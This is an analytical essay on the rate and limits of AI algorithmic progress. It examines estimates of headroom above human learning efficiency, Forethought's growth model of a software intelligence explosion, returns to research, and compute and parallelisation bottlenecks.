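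*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three popular estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient. The first is that the compute needed for training halves every eight months. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The third, from *The Price of Progress*, is threefold a year. These rates are similar, but the first is for training and the third is for inference, so they don't directly confirm each other.

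Models have also become smaller for a given level of performance. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, has about 20 billion, used about as much training compute, and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The number of parameters fell about ninefold in five years, or by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The reduction at equal performance would be larger, since the smaller model scores higher. From the same pair of models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

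Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computation, that answer costs ten times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one set of puzzles at a high setting. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the best-value models was about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming.

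The first AI able to do a researcher's job may therefore need long reasoning that uses a lot of compute. This would limit how many copies a fixed stock of chips could run until better software reduced the compute each copy needed.

### What distorts the measures

Developers can train on material that closely resembles a benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises ability at real work. This makes measured progress faster than real progress. Ho thinks this calls for only a modest correction, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

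Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, is a bigger problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's training would show a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but the large model had to be trained first, so total compute increased. Distillation does reduce the compute needed for each answer, but it can't by itself produce a model much better than the best existing one, so counting distilled models exaggerates progress at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left them out for this reason.

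Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller network for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Answers can therefore get cheaper because developers spend more on training, even if the software hasn't improved. For the same reason, multiplying the annual gain in training efficiency by the annual gain in inference efficiency would exaggerate overall progress.

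### What a trend can reveal about the limit

Efficiency can't rise forever, but a steady trend gives little information about where it will stop. Suppose that efficiency follows an S-shaped curve, in which growth slows as it approaches a ceiling:

growth rate = g × (1 − efficiency ÷ ceiling)

If efficiency triples every year when the ceiling is far away, it will still rise 2.7-fold a year when it has reached a tenth of the ceiling, and 1.7-fold when it has reached half. No existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish 2.7-fold growth from tripling. On this curve, the estimates would therefore look the same whether AI software was a factor of ten or a factor of a billion below its ceiling.

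The 2024 paper checked for a change of pace by comparing progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. It found no sign of a slowdown, but it had too little data to detect a small one. Even if the pace is constant, improvements could be getting harder to find, with labs keeping progress steady only by adding staff. Tadepalli estimates that the staff of leading AI labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

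Such trends can end, as one did in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. According to a review of earlier work in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, successive versions of CPLEX, a leading solver, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. That is 2.7 times a year, the same as the paper's own estimate for language models. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made solvers only nine times faster, or 12% a year. At the earlier rate, they would have become more than 100 million times faster.

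Progress was faster on mixed-integer problems, in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Algorithms for these problems became 50 times faster over the same period, or 23% a year. Solvers for SAT, the problem of whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, also kept improving. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers.

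*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that included chess and Go. Over several decades, the contribution from better algorithms ranged from half that of better hardware to about equal to it. Grace warned that these fields were probably atypical, because people tend to measure progress where it is fast. For chess, a later estimate cited by Tadepalli found that each doubling of research effort produced less than a doubling of efficiency, so engines kept improving but further gains took more and more research effort. A broader study of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated while others improved enormously.

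Stagnation doesn't prove that a field has reached its limit either, since there may be a better method that nobody has found. For a few problems, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, mathematicians have proved a minimum number of steps, and the best algorithms come close to it. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for learning a language or doing research.

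## How far AI software could improve beyond human learning

No one has proven a minimum for learning, so forecasters guess how far a machine could surpass the human brain, the best learner they know of. The fullest published estimate, by Davidson and Houlden at Forethought, puts the best possible learner 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above a person in efficiency. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to reach human efficiency gives software 6 to 16 OOMs of room to improve after AI automates research, or 6 to 16 years of progress if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year.

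### From today's training runs to the brain

The toy calculation assumes that training the AI takes 1e28 FLOP and a human lifetime takes 1e24, so AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. It also assumes that the trained AI does as much per FLOP as a human expert. This is consistent with Forethought's definition of automated research, in which AI gives a company 30 copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company that could use 1e21 FLOP/s to run its AI could support a million minds at 1e15 FLOP/s each, enough to replace each of 1,000 researchers with about 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

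Current models are trained with much less than 1e28 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1e27 operations to train, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article. That is about a third of the 3e27 suggested by extending the trend from GPT-4 to late 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used at most 1e26 FLOP, including post-training.

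Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. A commenter replying to backslashN guessed about 3e26 for Claude Fable, and *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's guess of about 1e27 for Claude Mythos. Epoch AI gives about 5e26 for Grok 4.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of a human lifetime | Gap in OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | at most 1e26 FLOP | at most 100 | at most 2 |
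| Claude Fable (outside guess) | 3e26 | 300 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 500 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 1e27 | nearly 1,000 | 3 |
| First automated researcher, as Forethought assumes | 1e28 | 10,000 | 4 |

None of these models can yet do all the work of an AI company's researchers, so the first one that can may need more compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, they will go from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP in about 17 months. An AI that automates research before then would start with a gap of three to four OOMs. If Anthropic's lower-compute training were enough, the gap would be only about two OOMs.

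The estimate for the brain is even less certain. Carlsmith's range for a lifetime of learning is 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP, so a model trained with 1e27 FLOP could have used one to five OOMs more. The comparison also treats a model that has studied nearly every subject as equivalent to a person who has mastered one or two, which makes the model look less efficient than it is. Forethought's range of two to six OOMs still seems reasonable, but the lower half now looks more likely than the upper.

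Part of the gap may also close before AI automates research. The commenter who guessed at Fable's training compute thought that methods introduced in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient, and that a new model as good as the first version of Fable would therefore need only about 1e26 FLOP. The more efficiency gains people and partly automated systems make before then, the fewer remain for a software intelligence explosion.

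### Seven advantages over a brain

To estimate the room above the brain, Forethought lists seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person:

| Advantage | Possible gain | OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| No time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
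| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| The best of human variation, combined and extended | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better communication between minds | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied together | 7,000 to 9e13 times | 4 to 14 |

Some of these ranges come from simple calculations. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to AI research, while a machine could do so for 24, so avoiding irrelevant material gives at least a threefold gain. For human variation, Forethought estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning is equivalent to adding about 30 IQ points. An extra 100 points, from combining the best mutations and making more changes of the same kind, would then be equivalent to ten times as much computation.

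Forethought estimates that AI software could gain a net 3 to 100 times from avoiding the brain's physical constraints, but this figure is closer to pure judgement, and Forethought admits that it is hard to know. Signals cross the brain slowly, and each synapse can adjust only to what happens near it. In an artificial network, training adjusts every weight according to its effect on the final output. Transformers can also use the same weights in many places, which a brain cannot do. But AI chips have constraints too, such as slow access to memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

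AI might find a better learning algorithm than the brain's because evolution makes mistakes. For example, a giraffe has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up to end close to where it began. The genome also holds only about 1e9 bits, which limits how complicated an inherited learning algorithm can be, whereas AI could write much longer ones. Cannell would expect far smaller gains, because he thinks evolution and engineering have already found most of the good solutions.

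### Does the brain have too little data?

The largest item depends on a rule for training language models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers studied how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger network and more data. Their results, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, imply that a network should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter and each second of experience counts as a token, the brain would need 2e15 seconds of experience, or 63 million years, compared with the 1e9 seconds in 30 years.

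By the same rule, a much smaller network trained on more data could match the brain's performance with far less computation. Forethought reports that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated a saving of 4.5 OOMs.

This can't be literally true. Cutting 1e24 FLOP by 4.5 OOMs leaves 3e19. Bhatia gives 1.8e19 for GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. If the rule applied to brains, a network trained with about twice as much computation as GPT-1 would perform as well as an adult human. The rule also implies that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, should have been enormously more capable than a person, which it wasn't. GPT-3.5 was trained with 2.6e24 FLOP, slightly more than a human lifetime, and had far more data per parameter than a brain.

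The most likely explanation is that brains learn much more from each piece of data than Transformers do. Counting one piece of data per second is also arbitrary. Cannell, for example, counts 100,000 bits per glance.

Forethought accepts that the best balance for a brain might be completely different. It argues more generally that animals die too young to learn for thousands of years, so evolution could not give a large brain as much experience as it could use. This is plausible, but we can't infer the size of the gain from it. The other six items multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude.

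### Do the gains multiply?

Multiplying the gains is correct only if each would still be fully available to a machine that already had all the others, and several of them overlap. Removing irrelevant material from a curriculum is one way to improve its quality. The brain's local method of adjusting synapses is listed under physical constraints, but replacing it would also count as a better learning algorithm. Some people presumably learn faster than others partly because of differences in how their brains learn. Better communication hardly belongs in the list, since it makes a team more productive without making any member a more efficient learner.

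Some of the gains also conflict. A network that needs two million times as much data as a person gets can't be very selective about its data, unless AI can produce excellent new data in enormous quantities.

Forethought cut the top of its range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might be counted twice. A better reason is that a total of 14 requires all seven gains to be at their highest at once. If the gains are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs, and about a 24% chance of exceeding 10. By this reasoning, the bottom of the range should rise from 4 to between 6 and 7. Overlap between the gains would lower both ends, so if one accepts the seven guesses, 4 to 10 is a fair summary of them.

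A more serious problem is that current AI already has several of these advantages. It trains day and night on far more data than any person sees, reuses weights, and adjusts them all at once, yet it still needs hundreds of times more computation than a person. The brain must therefore have some large advantage of its own, and the gains in the list add to human efficiency only if a machine can also have that advantage. No known law prevents this, but nobody has shown that the two sets of advantages are compatible. For example, the brain's way of learning a lot from little data might work only with synapses that adjust locally.

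### More ability, or the same ability for less

A gain in training efficiency can mean training a more capable system with the same compute, or training an equally capable system with less. Forethought uses the first meaning, and expects much less room for gains of the second kind.

If a person's learning takes 1e24 FLOP and efficiency could rise by another ten OOMs at the same level of ability, 1e14 FLOP would be enough to train an AI to the level of a human expert. A chatbot uses about that much for one answer. Taking all 16 OOMs off the 1e28 FLOP for the first automated researcher would leave 1e12 FLOP, which an H100 can do in a thousandth of a second. Neither amount is surely enough to learn a profession. But no similarly obvious limit rules out using 1e28 FLOP much better than anyone does today, because the resulting system could be more capable than any person.

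Past progress shows the same asymmetry. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithms improved about 20-fold for small training runs but more than 3,000-fold for large ones. If future improvements also work best at large scale, there will be much more room to increase ability than to make training cheaper.

More efficient training doesn't necessarily let a company run more copies of its AI. Suppose a company makes its training a million times more efficient and uses the whole gain to train a more capable AI researcher. The new researcher may need as much compute to run as the old one, in which case the company's chips can't run any more copies. So an estimate of ten orders of magnitude of headroom doesn't mean that the same chips could run ten billion times as many human-level workers.

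The Chinchilla results suggest a rough link between training and inference efficiency. If researchers match a model's performance with a network ten times smaller, the new network takes a tenth of the computation to run. It also needs only a tenth of the data, so it takes a hundredth of the computation to train. With other kinds of improvement, inference efficiency may improve as much as training efficiency. A hundredfold gain in training efficiency at a fixed level of ability would therefore reduce the computation needed for inference by a factor of 10 to 100.

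If a company closed the four-OOM gap to the brain entirely by shrinking its model, inference would take 100 times less compute. Since Forethought assumes that the AI already matches a human expert per FLOP, each copy would then need about 1e13 FLOP/s instead of 1e15. This is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, so it is not absurd. A machine could therefore overtake the brain in inference efficiency while only catching up with it in training efficiency.

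### How much the numbers can bear

In the online discussion of the estimate, one commenter asked why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million. Physical limits hardly constrain the answer, and the commenter could find no argument for the range. Davidson agreed that this item was especially ungrounded. He had included it to cover all other possible improvements, because a reviewer had pointed out that there might be some. He had asked various people how efficiency could exceed the brain's and how large the gains would be, and others had then reviewed the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty was wider than his range.

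The commenter's broader complaint was that probability distributions and simulations made these guesses look like evidence, and that casual readers would trust them too much. Davidson answered that he had included many warnings, and he agreed to add more. He also defended using explicit numbers, saying that other people can see what follows from them and substitute their own.

The commenter is right that nothing in the list rules out a limit of 2 OOMs above the brain, or 20. But writing the guesses down did make them easier to check. A second commenter added up the ranges and got 14 OOMs at the top end, where the paper had originally given 12. Davidson corrected the sum but left the final figure at 10. So the cut to 10 reflects his judgement about what seems believable, rather than a calculation based on a particular amount of double counting.

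The second commenter didn't find 14 OOMs so extreme, because the cost of a transistor fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains would start from the level of the brain. This is a good reason not to use transistors as a guide, but it doesn't provide a better guide.

Forethought had noted that the largest well-supported historical gain in AI training efficiency was about two OOMs, for models at the level of GPT-2. The commenter pointed out that this measured the reduction in training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, which is the kind of gain with less room to grow. Davidson agreed that this weakened his case against a high ceiling. In his growth model, he tried raising the top of the range for efficiency gains above the brain from 10 OOMs to 16, which mainly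 made the largest explosions more likely.

### What theory can prove about the ceiling

There must be a limit to how good AI software can get on any fixed set of chips. A machine with 100 gigabytes of memory has 8e11 bits, so its memory can hold 2^(8e11) different combinations of program and data. That number has about 240 billion digits, but it is finite, and one of those combinations must make the machine the best researcher it can be. We can't tell from this how good that researcher would be. The best program might be ten times better than today's or a billion times better.

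For inference, the only obvious lower limit on computation is the work of reading the question and writing the answer. A thousand tokens contain roughly 20,000 bits, while a chatbot performs about 1e14 operations to produce a reply. These numbers differ by almost ten orders of magnitude, and no theorem determines how much of the computation is necessary.

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with much simpler problems. They can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they often assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and work out what follows. One of these is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another problem is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced these times only slightly, without lowering the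 exponents, and many researchers assumed that nobody could lower them.

Claude found an algorithm that refutes both assumptions. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens it, solving 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude checked the paper's main results in the proof language Lean.

The method skips unnecessary arithmetic. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading off certain entries of the result. Standard fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm adapts one from 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other algorithms and failed.

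This is a large theoretical advance with a tiny practical gain. For a list of a billion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any extra work the more complicated algorithm does at each step. A tenfold saving would require a list of 10^1250 numbers, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Later improvements might lower the exponents much further, but this result doesn't show that they will.

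It does show that a long, unsuccessful search is weak evidence of a barrier, even when many experts rely on the barrier existing. This counts somewhat against Cannell's argument that a much better design for intelligence would probably have turned up by now. But the search eventually found an algorithm only slightly better than the old one, which is roughly what Cannell would expect. A single advance can also help with many problems. Researchers had linked many other problems to these two to argue that they were hard as well, and the same links now make many of them easier. The new method doesn't help with SAT, which is still assumed to be hard.

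Some proofs that 3SUM and shortest paths are hard remain correct, but they apply only to restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, an algorithm that works only by comparing simple sums of three numbers from the list does need about n² steps to solve 3SUM. The new algorithm uses other operations, so such proofs don't apply to it. A proof that today's neural networks could not become much more efficient would have the same weakness, because AI researchers could switch to a different design.

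Even a fully general limit of this kind might not constrain AI much. The assumptions about 3SUM and shortest paths concern exact answers for the hardest inputs. Human and AI researchers usually need only a good answer to the problem at hand, which can take far less computation.

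## How headroom changes takeoff speed in growth models

Forecasters use growth models to estimate how fast AI would approach the ceiling, because even a reliable estimate of the ceiling would not show this. Economists developed these models to relate research effort to technological progress. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought includes the distance to the ceiling as an input. In this model, headroom mostly determines how far an intelligence explosion goes, while its starting speed depends on other factors.

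### Four inputs and a loop

The model begins when AI can do all the research at an AI company, and it holds the company's computing power constant from then on. Software then improves one doubling at a time. A doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. After each one, the model updates two numbers:

- next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
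- next r = current r − (starting r ÷ N)

Returns to research, r, is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. The last input, p, accounts for the difficulty of working in parallel and the need for experiments. When p is at its median of 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by only 23%.

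| Input | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is relative to the recent doubling time, which Forethought puts at three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 after comparing several estimates. AI researchers in one survey expected the equivalent of 10 when asked directly and 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple formula gave 15 by multiplying a factor of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers by a factor of 5.5 for having them think 30 times faster. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easier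 improvements.

Without a ceiling, r would stay constant, and at the median values software would become infinitely good after about 11 months. To prevent this, the model lowers r by the same amount at every doubling, until r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall rate, including the contribution of extra computing power. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

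Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Forethought cites Greenblatt's guess that six years of progress, or about a millionfold increase in effective compute, could let a company run 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in one year, because that would need about 30 orders of magnitude of room for improvement or a new kind of AI.

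### What more room does

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. Because r falls in a straight line, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r. This is a sixth of the way if r starts at 1.2 and 58% of the way if it starts at 2.4. If r starts below 1, as it does in about 40% of the simulations, progress slows from the start, however far away the ceiling is.

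Adding up the changes in doubling time gives the peak speed:

peak speed ÷ starting speed ≈ 2^(pN[(1 − 1/r) − (ln r)/r])

To use this formula, we have to convert OOMs into doublings. Eleven OOMs is normally about 37 doublings, but the model treats 11 OOMs of training efficiency as 11 years of overall progress. That is 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings at one every three months. The number is larger mainly because better training also makes the AI more capable, and the model gives that more weight than extra copies. The published results also require something like this conversion, because ten years of overall progress is 80 doublings, which no simulation could reach if the ceiling were only 37 doublings away.

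The table shows the model's results with an initial speed-up of 8 and p at 0.3. These are new calculations from the published model, and Davidson and Houlden did not report them. In the first row, AI starts four OOMs less efficient than a human learner and can never exceed human efficiency.

| Room for improvement | First year's progress, r = 0.6 | First year's progress, r = 1.2 | First year's progress, r = 2.4 | Peak ÷ starting speed, r = 1.2 | Peak ÷ starting speed, r = 2.4 |
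| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 OOMs (none above the brain) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.0 years | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 OOMs | 1.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years | 1.2 | 9 |
| 11 OOMs | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 10 years | 1.3 | 58 |
| 16 OOMs | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 15 years | 1.5 | 360 |

Headroom has almost no effect at the beginning. With r at 1.2, software doubles just under three times in the first month whether the ceiling is 4 or 16 OOMs away. Over the first year, seven OOMs of room above the brain add 1.6 years of progress to the 2.8 that AI would make without that room. The initial speed-up matters more. With the ceiling at 11 OOMs and r at 1.2, raising the speed-up from 2 to 32 increases the first year's progress from 1.1 years to 6.7.

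In the median case, progress accelerates for less than five months and is fastest after about 1.8 OOMs. An AI that started four OOMs behind human learning would therefore progress fastest before it caught up with the brain. Room for efficiency above the brain would affect that period only by making r fall more slowly on the way.

Headroom matters much more when returns are high than when r is near 1. If r starts at 2.4, AI uses up most of the available room within the first year, so the amount of room largely determines how much progress it makes. With no room above the brain's efficiency, it would reach the ceiling in under nine months. Doubling the distance to the ceiling also roughly squares the peak speed-up, because N is in the exponent.

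The peaks depend heavily on how OOMs are converted to doublings. If N were 37 instead of 88, the peak at 11 OOMs would be about 1.1 times the starting speed for r = 1.2, and between 5 and 6 times for r = 2.4.

The highest peaks are also hard to believe for practical reasons. A 58-fold acceleration would cut the doubling time from 11 days to under five hours, far less than it takes to train a large AI model today. In one variant of the growth model, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, halving their length whenever the pace of progress doubles. Forethought found that this hardly changed the chances of three or ten years of progress in a year. But the variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter without limit, a strong assumption when they would have to finish in hours.

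### Does r fall in a straight line?

Davidson and Houlden chose the straight line for simplicity, and they warn that it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay close to their current level until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. Or returns might fall much earlier, for example because most of the remaining improvements need huge experiments that the company cannot run.

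Suppose r stayed at 1.2 for the first 10 of the 11 OOMs. Progress would accelerate to 16 times its starting speed, and AI would cover those 10 OOMs in about ten months. If r instead declined in a straight line, AI would make 4.4 years of progress in a full year. If the ceiling were only four OOMs away and r stayed at 1.2 for the first three, progress would peak at 2.3 times its starting speed. So if r stays flat, room above the brain matters even when returns are modest.

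If r instead fell from 1.2 to 1 within the first order of magnitude, progress would peak at about 1.2 times its starting speed. Further gains would still be possible, but each would take AI longer than the last.

The argument for a flat r is that a distant ceiling shouldn't affect research much. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* predicts that returns will drop as software approaches the theoretical limit for its hardware, but adds that they could stay high for a while if today's AI is far from that limit. But in many fields, research gets harder long before anyone reaches a physical limit. Gains in linear programming, for example, shrank after 2001, though no one had shown that the solvers were near the best possible. No one has measured r near a ceiling for anything like AI research, so the choice between these shapes is mostly guesswork. That choice can change the result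 as much as adding several OOMs of headroom can.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, concludes that software has probably been growing faster than research effort, which implies an r above 1. It estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, based on a range between estimates of eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running models. It adds that new capabilities may have mattered more than efficiency, although they are harder to measure.

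Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate for image recognition and adjusted it in several steps:

- Training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.
- They doubled this to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce a more capable model as well as a cheaper one.
- Including improvements made after the main training run raised it to 4.
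- They cut it to 3 because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- They cut it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy improvements at ever larger scales of hardware.
- They cut it to 1.2 to allow for improvements that people will have used up by 2030.

Only some of these steps are based on measurements. The capability adjustment comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which gave factors of 1.7 and 2.5. When Forethought counted only reductions in the cost of running models, it got an r of 1 to 2.

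The fifth step could cut r by far too little. It uses the ratio between two estimates of progress in image recognition, with doubling times of 9 and 16 months. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that nearly all the training gains in language models grew with scale, and that the gains that didn't were only 9% a year. Using those figures to remove the scale-dependent part would cut r almost ninefold, to well below 1. The experiments left out post-training and better data, so the true cut is probably smaller, but it may still be much larger than the one Davidson and Houlden made.

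The last step depends on headroom. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limit and would gain three of those by 2030, so r would lose three tenths of its value. If the limit were only 6 OOMs away, the same calculation would give a starting r of 0.85, and AI progress would never accelerate. If it were 20 OOMs away, the starting r would be 1.45. The simulations draw r and the distance to the limit independently, so they leave out this connection and probably understate how much headroom matters.

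Researchers also dispute how much of past progress to credit to human labour. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so an estimate that counts only people credits them with the benefits of that growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two thirds of the weight in AI research and labour one third, which reduces the returns to labour by about a factor of three, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate only from 4 to 3 for this reason. A threefold cut at that step would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5.

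The same post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. This would be better evidence than historical growth rates, because headcount and compute have grown together at most AI companies, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Whether experiments would run short

If AI research needs experiments, a company could have millions of excellent researchers waiting for chips. Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Of the software fields they looked at, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that the experiments matter. They also point out that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated much of research without an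 explosion of progress.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of compute, but when it is below 1, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett found no good estimate for AI research, so they used one for American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. They argue that at that value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

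In a standard formula that weights labour and compute equally, unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). A σ of 0.7 gives a limit of about 5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rounds slightly differently and gets 6. Even at six times the recent pace, the 22 years of software progress needed to reach an 11-OOM ceiling would take at least 3.7 years. Headroom would then matter very little in the first year, because software could not improve fast enough to get near the ceiling.

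Davidson, replying in that note, thinks a limit of 6 is implausibly low. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of these. He considers a limit above about 30 most likely. He also raises several problems with applying the manufacturing figure to AI:

- The studies behind such figures usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. In an intelligence explosion, the ratio of labour to compute would change by many OOMs.
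- Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days.
- The studies measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

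Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those a company can run. Davidson responds that the number of these experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If they were the main bottleneck, progress should have slowed. This is a strong reply, though progress might have been faster still with more of these experiments.

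Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research. They collected data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

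Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, high enough to avoid a compute bottleneck. Their second measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second model, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

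In Whitfill and Wu's theory, whether an explosion is possible depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is roughly the same as in Forethought's model, an r above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

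In his reply, Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute by at least five OOMs in under a year despite the bottleneck. He expects compute to matter little at first and much more after a few OOMs. If he is right, the bottleneck could end an explosion well before software gets near its ceiling, and any remaining room for software improvement would matter only once the company had more chips.

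A company may also be unable to divide research among so many workers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. In AI research, some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work.

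Forethought's p allows for diminishing returns to parallel work, but each doubling of the workforce still raises the pace of progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce gets. Trammell instead limits how many researchers can usefully work together at any time, and this limit rises as coordination methods improve. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but it is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely, even when r is above 1.

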